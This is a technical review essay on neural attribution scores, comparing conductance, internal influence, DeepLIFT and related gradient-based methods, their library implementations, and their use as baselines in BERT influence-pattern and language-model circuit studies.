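Summing the gradients measures how the output would respond if every coordinate rose by the same small amount, which is an arbitrary direction for a token's vector. Using the length of the gradient vector instead loses the sign, and the length stays the same under rotations but not under other changes of coordinates. Multiplying the gradient by the token's change along the path restores the sign and removes the dependence on coordinates, but the result approximates conductance. Anyone who reports one internal influence score per token should therefore say how they reduced the gradient to one number, because another method could rank the tokens differently.

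Vast and colleagues instead added up each neuron's conductance over all the tokens to get one score per neuron. Internal influence works better with this kind of sum. Adding up a neuron's gradients over the tokens gives the output's response when that neuron rises by the same amount at every token, which is an intervention one could carry out. The objection about coordinates doesn't apply, because the sum is over copies of one neuron rather than over a vector.

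### The comparison with DeepLIFT

When Shrikumar and colleagues published the fast algorithm in 2018, they compared it with DeepLIFT, which needs no path. DeepLIFT runs the network on the real input and on the baseline input. Its Rescale rule then replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input. In the capped network, y rises from 0 to 2 while z rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so y gets 1/2 × 2 = 1, the correct total. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately and is the default for fully connected layers.

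They used the digit-recognition test described earlier, with a black image as the baseline input. The quantity of interest was the top class's score minus the average score of all classes. The full results include a run with 100 steps and one with the Rescale rule alone.

| Method | Error, first convolutional layer | Error, second convolutional layer | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
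| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Using ten times as many steps did not reduce conductance's error, so the error can't have come mainly from the approximation. It must come from the test, which resets only a tenth of the units, while completeness applies to the whole layer. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule did about as well as conductance, so DeepLIFT's clear lead in the second layer came from the RevealCancel rule.

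The run times make conductance look slower than it should. Going from 10 to 100 steps added 519 seconds, or about 6 seconds per step. If every step took that long, the steps in the 10-step run took only about 58 of its 564 seconds, and the rest was overhead. Shrikumar and colleagues put each image's points in a separate batch and noted that better batching would help. Their results are a useful record of how conductance compared with competing methods in 2018, but they come from a small image network, so they are poor evidence about accuracy or speed on a language model.

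### What the libraries compute

Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents both scores and several others with similar names. The table gives the exact values for the example network, and Captum approximates these values.

| Name in Captum | What it computes | Result for the example network |
|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance | Total conductance of each unit | y1: 4, y2: −1.5 |
| InternalInfluence | Average gradient along the path between inputs | y1: 2, y2: 3 |
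| LayerIntegratedGradients | Integrated gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer | y1: 4, y2: −1.5 |
| LayerGradientXActivation | Gradient times activation at the real input | y1: 8, y2: −1.5 |
| NeuronConductance | One unit's conductance for each input | for y1: 2 from x1, 2 from x2 |
| NeuronIntegratedGradients | Integrated gradients with one unit's value as the output | for y1: 1 from x1, 1 from x2 |

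LayerConductance and InternalInfluence both default to 50 steps and a baseline input of zero. Only LayerConductance can return the convergence delta, Captum's name for the gap between the total of its scores and F(x) − F(x').

Both functions list Gauss–Legendre quadrature as their default rule. It chooses the points and their weights together, so that the weighted average is very accurate for smooth functions. For InternalInfluence, Captum uses both the points and the weights, and the result on the example network is exactly right. For LayerConductance, Captum uses only the points. It multiplies the change in the unit's value between neighbouring points by the gradient at the earlier point, giving a left-hand sum on an uneven grid. With the default 50 steps, this gives y1 a conductance of about 3.90 and makes the layer's total about 4 per cent too low.

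Gauss–Legendre points also leave out both ends of the path, as shown in the code of tdhook, a smaller library that adapted its integration rules from Captum. With 50 steps, each gap is only about 0.05 per cent of the path, but any change in output there is missed. Choosing the trapezoid option in LayerConductance closes the gaps and gives 3.92. The calculation is still a left-hand sum, despite the option's name. The weights of tdhook's trapezoid rule sum to 1 − 1/n instead of 1, so with 50 points, a constant gradient of 3 gets an average of 2.94.

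Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients is convenient for text because it can start from token indices, since it interpolates between the layer's values rather than between the inputs. At the embedding layer, this is ordinary integrated gradients. Deeper in the model, it differs from conductance by following a straight line between the layer's values, and also by keeping anything that bypasses the layer fixed at its value for the real input. In LayerConductance, the values that bypass the layer change along the path too.

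For example, let the input x go from 0 to 1, with a skip connection s = x, an attention output a = x², and F = s·a. The conductance of a is 2/3, and the convergence delta shows that the other 1/3 of the change in F is missing. LayerIntegratedGradients holds s at 1 and attributes the whole change in F to a. The convergence delta is then zero, even though F depends on s as much as on a.

TruLens instead treats integrated gradients as a special case of InternalInfluence that starts at the input, averages over a straight path and multiplies by the activation. For language models, the user can start the path at the embedding layer. InternalInfluence has no default distribution, so the user must choose one, such as the path or a single input. By default, it multiplies by the activation, so its scores differ from those of Captum's function of the same name. A paper that uses "internal influence"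 as a baseline therefore needs to name the library and the settings used.

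## Both scores as baselines for influence patterns in BERT

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, by Kaiji Lu, Zifan Wang, Piotr Mardziel and Anupam Datta (2021), contains the fullest test of conductance and internal influence as baselines on text. Both scores rate one part of a network at a time, whereas Lu and colleagues wanted to find whole routes from a word in the sentence, through BERT's layers, to the place where the model fills in a missing word. For each word, their method picks a chain of nodes, one per layer. They then keep only those nodes and check whether the reduced model still answers correctly. For comparison, they run the same test on nodes chosen by conductance and internal influence.

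### Patterns and their influence

A node here is the whole vector that BERT computes for one token at one layer, so a ten-token sentence has ten nodes per layer. Attention lets any token's vector affect any other's in the next layer, so Lu and colleagues count at least a million paths for a typical sentence.

An influence pattern is a sequence of nodes that represents every path that passes through them in that order. The pattern [word, output] covers every path from the word to the output. Adding a node narrows this set, and a pattern with one node in every layer covers a single path.

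The influence of a pattern π is

I(x, π) = Σ_{p in π} E[ Π_i ∂p_i/∂p_{i−1} ]

For each path p, one multiplies the derivatives along its steps, averages the product over the distribution of interest, and adds up the results. The average runs over the straight line from a baseline input to the real sentence. (The paper prints the line as x + α(x − x_b), which leads away from the baseline input x_b, but its text describes the right one.)

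In the example network (y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = −x2/2, F = y1² + 3·y2), the pattern [x2, F] covers both routes from x2 to the output. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its influence is the average of 4α − 1.5, which is 0.5. The influence of [x2, y1, F] is 2, and that of [x2, y2, F] is −1.5.

Nobody could add up a million paths for every pattern, but the chain rule removes the need. Suppose three routes lead from s to h, with products 1, 2 and 3, and two lead from h to t, with products 4 and 5. The pattern [s, h, t] covers six paths, with products 4, 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15. These sum to 54, which is also (1 + 2 + 3) × (4 + 5). Each bracket is the full derivative between two neighbouring nodes of the pattern, and software can compute it without listing the routes. Lu and colleagues prove the general rule in the same way:

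I(x, π) = E[ Π_i ∂π_i/∂π_{i−1} ]

The derivatives have to be multiplied before they are averaged. Suppose one derivative is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and the next is 0 on the first half and 2 on the second. Their product is 0 everywhere, so its average is 0, but multiplying their separate averages would give 1.

### Adding one node per layer

The order of averaging matters for the search too. Standard algorithms for finding the best route through a graph build long routes out of the best short ones, and they can't do that here, because the value of the second half of a route depends on which first half it follows. Lu and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which they call guided pattern refinement:

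1. Start with the pattern [word, output].
2. Try each token's vector at the first layer as an extra node, and keep the one that gives the pattern the highest influence.
3. Leave that node in place and do the same at the next layer, until the pattern reaches the position of the missing word.

With ten tokens and five layers to fill, the search tries 50 candidates instead of 100,000 complete patterns. If a word's total influence favours the wrong answer, the search looks for the pattern with the strongest influence towards that answer.

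A greedy search can miss the best pattern. Suppose two paths through node a1 have an influence of 3 each, while the paths through a2 have 5 and 0. The search picks a1 because its paths total 6 rather than 5, and so misses the single path worth 5. Lu and colleagues say they can't guarantee the best result. As a check, they drew 1,000 random patterns for each of 100 words, and the search's pattern beat practically all of them. This test is easy because a random pattern jumps between unrelated words. An exhaustive search on a few short sentences would have been slow but much more informative.

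Within each layer, a second stage of the search picks either one attention head or the skip connection, which copies a token's vector forward, to link two chosen vectors. Skip connections made up 75.4 per cent of the nodes it picked. So a word's information mostly stays at the word's own position for several layers, and moves to the position of the missing word in later layers.

The patterns also suggest that BERT relies on some ungrammatical cues. In "the author that the guards like is young", "that" only marks the start of a clause. But in sentences with a singular subject, the pattern for "that" ran through the same attention head as the subject's pattern, as if BERT were treating "that" as a singular pronoun. Lu and colleagues present this as speculation drawn from examples, and that caution seems right.

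### How the two scores become rivals

For each baseline method, Lu and colleagues build a pattern from the nodes with the highest score in each layer. The conductance baseline is closely related to their own method. For a pattern with one inner node h, the influence is E[(∂q/∂h)·(∂h/∂x_i)], where q is the quantity of interest. Multiplying this by the input's change, x_i − x'_i, gives the conductance of h for input i, as Dhamdhere and colleagues defined it. In the example network, x2 changes by 1, so the influences of 2 and −1.5 equal the conductances.

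Lu and colleagues write that the pattern's influence "reduces to" conductance, but their formula leaves out the change in the input. This would hardly matter if the input were a single number, since every candidate node's score would be multiplied by the same factor. But a word is represented by a vector with hundreds of coordinates, and each changes by a different amount. Suppose one coordinate changes by 0.1 and another by 2. Node A has an influence of 5 from the first coordinate, and node B has an influence of 1 from the second. A has the higher influence, 5 to 1, but B has the higher conductance, 2 to 0.5.

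The larger difference appears with two or more inner layers. Take a network in which the input s goes from 0 to 1, with a1 = s, a2 = s, b1 = 4·a2, b2 = 5·a1 − 2·a2 and the output b1 + b2. The influence of each route is:

| | Through b1 | Through b2 | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Through a2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Conductance | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The nodes with the highest conductance in their layers are a1 and b1, and nothing flows from one to the other. If we keep those two and set the rest to zero, the output falls from 7 to 0. The greedy search also starts with a1, but then looks for a node that continues the path from a1, and picks b2. Keeping a1 and b2 gives an output of 5. This is an argument for searching over patterns, because conductance scores each node over all the routes through it, and the highest-scoring nodes in successive layers may not connect.

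Internal influence has a worse problem because it also ignores how much a node's value changes between the baseline and the input. BERT predicts at the position of the missing word, which holds [MASK] in both the real sentence and an all-[MASK] baseline. In the early layers, the vector at that position contains little information about the subject, but skip connections link it directly to the output. As a toy version, let F = m + 0.5·s, where m represents that vector and s the subject's vector. If m stays fixed while s goes from 0 to 1, internal influence ranks m first, with a score of 1 against 0.5 for s, while conductance gives m zero and s 0.5. Keeping m and deleting s would remove all the information the model gets from the sentence about the verb. Something like this probably happened in BERT, though Lu and colleagues don't report which nodes internal influence chose.

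Internal influence also does not depend on the word where a pattern starts. It is the average gradient of the output with respect to a node, so every word in a sentence would get the same pattern.

### The comparison

Lu and colleagues used seven tasks, each a choice between two answers:

| Task | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Verb after an object clause | the author that the guard likes … young | is / are |
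| Verb after a subject clause | the author that likes the guard … young | is / are |
| Verb inside a complement | the mechanic said the author … young | is / are |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | the author next to the guard … young | is / are |
| Reflexive, number | the author that the guard likes hurt … | himself / themselves |
| Reflexive, gender | some wizard who can dress our man can clean … | himself / herself |
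| Sentiment | a short film review | positive / negative |

For each of the six grammar tasks, they sampled 1,000 sentences from fixed templates, balanced between types such as a singular subject followed by a plural noun. They ran these through a BERT with 6 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. For sentiment, they fine-tuned a BERT with 12 layers and used 220 short examples. The quantity of interest was the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The baseline input replaced every word with the [MASK] embedding, and they averaged influence over 50 points on the line between the baseline and the actual input.

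To test a method on a sentence, the researchers combined the patterns of all the words that favour the correct answer. At each layer they kept the vectors in those patterns, replaced the others with zeros, and passed the result to the next layer. Each baseline method kept the same number of nodes. They also included two other baselines: random nodes, averaged over 50 draws, and the route with the largest product of attention weights. The table gives the accuracy of each reduced model, with the means over tasks added.

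| Task | Influence patterns | Conductance | Internal influence | Attention weights | Random nodes | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object clause | .96 | .93 | .66 | .61 | .55 | .96 |
| Subject clause | .99 | .91 | .71 | .55 | .60 | 1.0 |
| Complement | 1.0 | .88 | .50 | .49 | .55 | 1.0 |
| Prepositional phrase | .96 | .90 | .56 | .63 | .55 | 1.0 |
| Reflexive, number | .98 | .71 | .68 | .56 | .55 | .83 |
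| Reflexive, gender | .99 | .95 | .50 | .65 | .56 | .73 |
| Sentiment | .97 | .94 | .49 | .47 | .52 | .92 |
| Mean | .98 | .89 | .59 | .57 | .55 | .92 |

Influence patterns rank first on every task and conductance second. Lu and colleagues describe everything below conductance as random guessing. That slightly understates the performance of internal influence, which beat random nodes by 11 to 13 points on three tasks, while the random results varied by less than 2 points between draws. It did worse than random nodes on three other tasks.

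According to the paper's introduction, patterns are on average 74 per cent more accurate than the attention-based method and 25 per cent more accurate than the "layer-based" ones, meaning conductance and internal influence. The 74 per cent is easy to recover, since .98 is about 73 per cent more than .57, but the 25 per cent is not. The gain is 10 per cent over conductance, 67 per cent over internal influence, and 33 per cent over the average of the two. The nearest match is the 24-point difference between .98 and that average, .74. If the number comes from there, the claim mixes a relative gain with a difference in points. In any case, a single average is not very informative about either method, because conductance nearly works and internal influence mostly fails.

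The lead over conductance averages 9 points across the seven tasks. The number task for reflexives has a gap of 27 points, which accounts for over two-fifths of the total lead, and the other six tasks average 6 points. On sentiment, the gap is 3 points, or about seven reviews.

### More accurate than the model it explains

On three of the seven tasks, removing most of BERT's paths makes it more accurate. On gender agreement, accuracy rises from .73 to .99. An explanation of BERT's behaviour ought to reproduce its mistakes as well, so these gains count against Lu and colleagues' reading of the results as showing how well influence patterns account for that behaviour.

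In the table, the intact model gets 27 per cent of the gender sentences wrong and the reduced model 1 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 26 per cent. For conductance, which has an accuracy of .95, the minimum is 22 per cent. The method with the higher accuracy could well be less faithful to the intact model on this task.

The improvement occurs because the selection uses the correct answer and keeps patterns only for words that favour it. The correct answer enters through the quantity of interest, which is the correct score minus the wrong one. In gender sentences coded masculine–feminine, where the nearby noun differs in gender from the subject, the intact model scores only .32 because that noun pushes it toward the wrong answer. The selection drops the noun's pattern, which removes the error.

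The test may therefore come close to deleting unhelpful words from the sentence. Most of a word's pattern stays at the word's own position, so keeping the patterns of the helpful words means keeping roughly their columns of vectors and blanking out the rest. The sparsity figures fit this reading. On the object-clause task, the kept nodes still allow about 6 per cent of all paths. Each path has six nodes to choose, so if the share is even, about 60 per cent of the nodes are kept at each step, and these can cover more than half of the sentence.

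A simple control would settle this by replacing the unhelpful words with [MASK] in the input, leaving the inside of the model unchanged, and measuring the accuracy. If the accuracy is also .98, the choice of inner nodes contributes very little.

The baseline methods use the same quantity of interest, but Lu and colleagues don't report whether those methods also drop the unhelpful words, so the same bias may or may not have helped them. If conductance had to choose from all the words, part of its 9-point deficit comes from that difference rather than from the lack of a search.

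These problems affect the four verb tasks least, because the intact model is nearly perfect on them and accuracy is therefore almost the same as agreement with the model. On those tasks, patterns average .98, conductance .91 and internal influence .61. If not for the zeros, I would conclude at most that patterns lead conductance by about 7 points.

### The test keeps more than the pattern

An influence pattern specifies routes through the network, but the test keeps every connection between two kept nodes, including connections that belong to no pattern. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much such extra connections can matter. They extracted 75 circuits (small subgraphs that carry out a task) for copying a token from earlier in the text, using five language models. They tested each circuit once with all the outgoing connections of its nodes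 and once with only the connections that the search had selected. Including all the outgoing connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The influence figures hint at a similar effect in BERT. On the grammar tasks, the patterns carry between 22 and 33 per cent of the positive influence. On sentiment they carry 7 per cent, yet the reduced model's accuracy is .97. Either the kept nodes pass along more than the patterns themselves or very little influence is enough, and both are likely. Accuracy on a choice between two answers depends only on which answer scores higher, so a model can lose nine-tenths of the difference between the scores and still be right every time.

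Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different connections could do the same job. A set of nodes that preserves accuracy may therefore be one of many sufficient sets, so the greedy search can succeed without finding the route BERT mainly uses.

### Zeros in place of the other nodes

BERT normalises each token's vector at the end of every layer, so an all-zero vector never arises in ordinary use. A zeroed token also still receives attention, and because the attention weights must sum to one, this reduces the contribution of the kept tokens. When a large part of the sentence is zeroed at every layer, the reduced model runs on inputs quite unlike those it was trained on.

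Setting vectors to zero also doesn't match the scores, which all describe a change from the all-[MASK] sentence to the real one. Zeroing a vector that is the same in both sentences may do a lot of damage, whereas returning it to its value in the all-[MASK] run, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with their units, would do none.

Replacing inputs with zero can also favor one kind of score over another. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier by deleting the pixels that each method ranked highest. The ranking of the methods changed with the value that replaced the pixels. They trace this to an effect that occurs even in a linear model, where setting an input x_i with weight w_i to zero lowers the output by w_i·x_i. Scores that include the input's size, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients,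 therefore perform best. Adding random noise to the input instead changes the output in proportion to w_i alone, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad perform best.

Using zeros therefore gives conductance an advantage over internal influence from the start, as it did when Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from Inception. The proof covers the inputs of linear models and the experiments used images, so neither shows how large the effect is in BERT.

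The evidence for language models is mixed. The most relevant study is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, because it is also about agreement.

That 2025 paper switched off the 1 per cent of units that mattered most for each grammatical phenomenon, first by setting them to zero and then by setting them to their mean values, and compared the drops in accuracy. The drops correlated at .988 or higher in Llama, Mistral and three other model families, but at .766 in Gemma and only .541 in GPT-2. The correlation was high where the mean values were already close to zero, which they often weren't in GPT-2. Whether zeros are harmless in BERT therefore depends on how close its own mean vectors are to zero, which can be measured.

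A large gap between two methods can persist when the replacement value changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding backup attention heads (heads that take over when others fail) in GPT-2 small. The replacement values are zeros, mean values, values from other prompts, and random values with the same mean and spread. The better method scores between .941 and .974 with all four. The weaker one always scores lower, but its score changes from .603 with zeros to .753 with means. Arora and colleagues likewise found that their main results on subject–verb agreement held with both zeros and means.

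In BERT, a shift of 15 points would be enough to close the 9-point gap between influence patterns and conductance, but not the 30-point gap between conductance and internal influence. So the advantage of influence patterns still needs confirmation, while the order of the two older scores is probably correct, with the caveat that zeros favour conductance.

Tests that keep a few components and zero the rest have a further weakness, which is that the kept components can score well even when removing them from the full model does little harm. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ran such a test on the attention heads of Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" retained about 70 per cent of the full model's accuracy on its own, but removing the same heads lowered accuracy by only about 6 per cent. The paper suggests that such results can reflect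 redundancy, or the removal of heads that were interfering. The removal of interference also seems to explain what happened with the distracting nouns in BERT.

### Few other comparisons on text

Very few other text studies seem to use either score as a baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence on their sentiment and question classifiers, but both classifiers are small convolutional networks, and conductance was the method they were proposing. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to extend integrated gradients to a network's hidden units, and they regret that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution don't include it.

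Studies of language models that use conductance usually use it as a tool. Vast and colleagues use it to find neurons in a search model, and compare them with random neurons. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes the conductance of each layer for ten-word windows of text and uses the results as features to compare language models with brain activity. Neither study shows how conductance ranks against other scores.

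Both scores may be absent partly because they require someone to choose settings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of a comparison on subject–verb agreement because it requires choices, such as the baseline input, that nobody can tune without knowing the right explanation. Conductance and the path version of internal influence require the same choices.

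The evidence that influence patterns improve on conductance in a transformer comes largely from one experiment, which used two BERT models and one replacement value.

### What a fair rerun needs

The paper omits several details of the baseline methods, and some of these could change the ranking. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | In the BERT experiment | In a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Form of conductance | A formula for each input; no report of whether the choice of nodes was per word or per sentence | Per-word and total conductance as separate methods |
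| From vector to score | Unreported | One stated rule for each score |
| Negative scores | A sign rule for the search; unreported for the baseline methods | The same sign rule for every method |
| Words included | Only helpful words for patterns; unreported for the baseline methods | The same words for every method |
| Nodes kept | Equal totals; unreported whether equal in each layer | Equal numbers in each layer |
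| Answer used in selection | The correct one | The one the intact model prefers |
| Replacement value | Zero | Zero, the mean, and the value in the all-[MASK] run |
| Measure | Accuracy | Agreement with the intact model |

If internal influence gives every word in a sentence the same pattern, the combined set has only one node per layer, and the experimenters have to choose how to fill it up to the required size. Adding the next-highest-scoring nodes is the natural rule, and would be a fairer version of the method than adding nodes at random. Readers should know which rule the experiment used.

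Selecting nodes by the intact model's own preference removes the advantage of knowing the correct answer, but the selection could still steer the model to whichever answer it targets. A good check is to run the search for the answer the model rejects. If the reduced model then switches to that answer on nearly every sentence, the high scores in the original test came from the steering and are weak evidence of how BERT decides.

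Agreement can also take into account how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. Arora and colleagues compare the difference between the two answers' scores in the reduced model with the same difference in the intact model, after subtracting what remains when every node is ablated. A perfect result is 1. A reduced model that is more confident than the original scores above 1, and a measure of distance from 1 penalises the excess. They also run the reverse test, removing the selected nodes and keeping the rest, for which the ideal result is 0. The heads in the Llama example would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

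Because the templates are fixed, one could choose positions on one set of sentences, for example the subject's vector at layer 3, and test the same positions on new sentences. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) does this, using 1,000 examples to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. Its controls are random sets of the same size and the same mix of component types, which for BERT would mean random nodes with the same number in each layer. The paper also applies one task's circuit to another task. Removing a task's own attention heads and larger blocks often hurt performance on that task no more than removing another task's, so a rerun in BERT should check whether the nodes for verb agreement do just as well on reflexives.

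A test of routes as well as nodes should use a reduced model that passes information only along the connections in the patterns. Conductance and internal influence select nodes but not connections, so they can be compared with patterns only by the nodes they select, and the stricter test would apply only to patterns.

A test without any ablation would help too. Arras and colleagues mark the subject of the verb in natural sentences and measure how much of a method's positive score falls on it, in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. This test evaluates scores for input words, so it would suit conductance per word better than a ranking of inner nodes. It also assumes that the model uses the subject, which is the kind of assumption Cui and Fan criticise. BERT apparently uses "that" as a singular pronoun, so the test would penalise a method that correctly gave "that" a high score.

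Finally, a rerun should compare methods sentence by sentence and report the uncertainty of each difference, especially for the 220 sentiment examples. The original experiment took about a day on a single graphics card, so a rerun with three replacement values and the extra controls would probably take no more than a week or two.

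## Related scores in recent work on language-model neurons and circuits

Recent studies that score units inside language models seldom compute conductance. Most use one of four related scores, which multiply a gradient by a unit's value or by the change in that value. The four differ in where the gradient is evaluated, and in a small example the same unit can score anywhere from 1/2 to 1 depending on which is used.

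Many of these studies also start the path from a counterfactual baseline instead of a blank one. The counterfactual is a second input that differs from the original in one respect and has a different correct answer. In a test used by Arora and colleagues, the correct next word after "The parents" is "are", and after the counterfactual, "The parent", it is "is". The scores then describe the effect of that one difference, and researchers don't have to choose a neutral embedding.

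### The four formulas

Write y for a unit's value at the real input x, and y' for its value at the baseline input x'. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) average the gradient along the path between the two inputs, then multiply by the unit's total change:

IG-inputs = (y − y') · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y at x' + α(x − x')) dα

The name IG-inputs comes from Arora and colleagues. The integral in this score is the path version of internal influence, so IG-inputs is internal influence times the unit's change in value. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not test this combination in 2018. IG-inputs differs from conductance only by leaving out the covariance term, so a unit that rises and then returns to its starting value always scores zero.

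*Matryoshka attribution* calls this formula "technically mathematically incorrect". That is fair if the goal is to find the part of integrated gradients that passes through a unit, but the formula is still a usable measure of the output's average sensitivity to the unit times the unit's change. It is easy to confuse with conductance. Arora and colleagues print an integral for conductance in which the unit changes at a constant rate, which makes it IG-inputs, although their sum for computing conductance is correct.

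Marks and colleagues (2025) interpolate the hidden values instead of the inputs. If **y** stands for all the values in a layer and g for the part of the network above it, the score of neuron j is

IG-activations = (y_j − y'_j) · ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂y_j at **y**' + α(**y** − **y**')) dα

Here the whole layer moves in a straight line, as in Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients. Arora and colleagues give a different version, in which only neuron j moves and the others keep their real values. But they report that the method took ten backward passes. Moving neurons one at a time would take ten passes per neuron, and their model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so their code almost certainly moves many together.

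Dai and colleagues (2022) do write the formula for one neuron at a time. They raise the neuron from zero to its real value while the rest of its layer stays fixed:

Single-neuron scaling = y_j · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j with neuron j set to α·y_j) dα

Dai and colleagues used this score to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which are neurons that help the model recall a particular fact. These neurons are in the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. To check them, Dai and colleagues suppressed and amplified the neurons and observed how the model's answers changed.

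Only the neuron's value changes along this path, so the integral equals F with the neuron at its real value minus F with the neuron at zero. Ablation measures the same difference with only one forward pass per neuron and no gradients. The integral saves computation only if the code scales a whole layer together and reads off all the gradients at once, but the result is then a different score, IG-activations starting from zero.

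The fastest option takes the gradient only at the real input and multiplies it by the activation, y, or by the difference from the counterfactual, y − y'. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already used gradient times input to score a network's inputs. Circuit researchers call the version with differences attribution patching, Nanda's 2023 name for it. It estimates the result of activation patching, which copies a unit's value from the counterfactual run into the real run and measures the change in the output.

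A Taylor expansion shows why the estimate works. Near the real input, changing the neuron's value from y to u changes F by about (u − y)·∂F/∂y. The estimated drop in F is gradient times activation if u = 0, and the attribution patching score if u = y'. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) explain the u = 0 case in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*.

### An example that separates them

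Let x go from 0 to 1, with y1 = x², y2 = x and F = y1·y2. The gradient of F with respect to each unit is the other unit's value, and F rises from 0 to 1.

| Score | Values of (y1, y2) where it takes the gradient | y1 | y2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | (α², α) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | (α², α) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, whole layer | (α, α) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Single-neuron scaling | (α, 1) for y1, (1, α) for y2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
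| Gradient × activation | (1, 1) only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For y1, conductance is the integral of α × 2α, which is 2/3. IG-inputs multiplies the average of α, 1/2, by the total change in y1, 1, and so gives 1/2. The difference of 1/6 is the covariance term, which arises because y1 rises fastest near the end of the path, where the gradient with respect to y1 is largest. For y2, which rises at a constant rate, IG-inputs equals conductance.

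Only conductance and IG-activations sum to the change in the output, and they divide it differently. Conductance gives y1 a share of 2/3, which is natural because y1 contributes two of the three factors of x in F = x³. IG-activations gives y1 a share of 1/2 because it does not account for how the two units depend on x.

Single-neuron scaling and gradient times activation both give each unit full credit, because setting either unit to zero eliminates the output. The two scores agree here only because F is linear in each unit when the other stays fixed. In the capped network, scaling y up from zero gives a score of 1, but gradient times activation gives 0.

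The endpoints matter too when there are few steps. *Matryoshka attribution* treats attribution patching as integrated gradients with one step, which is correct if that step uses the gradient at the real input. Arora and colleagues point out that one benchmark's version of IG-inputs uses the gradient at the counterfactual instead. In the example, using that gradient would change both scores from 1 to 0.

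### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared how well different scores find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they computed scores from 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuits on 40 others. They kept the highest-scoring units, replaced the rest with their mean values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

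The first experiments used IG-activations. Circuits built from neurons inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of those layers' outputs, and gave similar results. This is probably because each neuron has its own nonlinear function, whereas the output coordinates are a more arbitrary way to describe a vector.

They then replaced IG-activations with RelP, a score that Jafari and colleagues published in 2025. RelP multiplies the unit's change by a gradient, but it computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy keeps three things fixed at their values for the current input:

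- the attention weights
- the number by which each normalisation step divides
- the factor by which each MLP neuron's activation function (SiLU) multiplies its input

Terms that are held constant can't saturate. When RelP also uses the halving rule for multiplications, it gives 1/2 to each unit in F = y1·y2. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for IG-activations in this study.

Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons chosen by RelP to get nearly perfect results, both when they kept only those neurons and when they removed them. RelP beat IG-activations in almost every setting. With RelP, neurons also did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's values as a large set of rarely active features. This is good evidence that single neurons are useful units for this task, though the sentences come from simple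 templates.

Arora and colleagues prove that RelP's scores are complete, but their proof multiplies each gradient by the activation itself. Their main experiment uses the difference in activation between two sentences, and the result doesn't carry over to that case. For example, if y1 and y2 both go from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3. At the real input, where both are 2, the halved gradients are 1 each. Multiplying each by a change of 1 gives scores that add up to only 2. The scores can still rank units well when their total is wrong, but they can't be read as shares of the change.

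They also scored the connections between 1,000 selected neurons. RelP preserved over 80 per cent of the model's preference with about 100,000 connections, out of up to 500,000 candidates for each sentence, and again beat integrated gradients. They label the integrated-gradients method IG-inputs and cite Hanna and colleagues, but their formula scales the first neuron of each connection up from zero, so readers can't tell from the label which score RelP beat.

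A further experiment changes neurons' activations directly. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six. On a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state, an effect that doesn't depend on how people described the neuron.

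### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) tests scores on larger components, namely attention heads and whole MLP blocks. It ranks either the components or the connections between them, keeps top-ranked subsets of various sizes, and sets everything else to its value on the counterfactual input. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's preference for the original answer that remains, so a score of 1 matches the full model.

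Arora and colleagues report the average distance of faithfulness from 1 for Llama 3.1, where lower is better. In the first task, the model must work out which of two people received something. The last two tasks use easier and harder science questions, respectively.

| Score | What it ranks | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easier | Science, harder | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
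| Attribution patching | Connections | .01 | .01 | .09 | .11 | .18 | .08 |
| IG-inputs | Connections | .01 | .00 | .14 | .11 | .22 | .10 |
| IG-activations | Connections | .01 | .00 | .13 | .30 | .37 | .16 |
| RelP | Connections | .01 | .00 | .11 | .15 | .15 | .08 |
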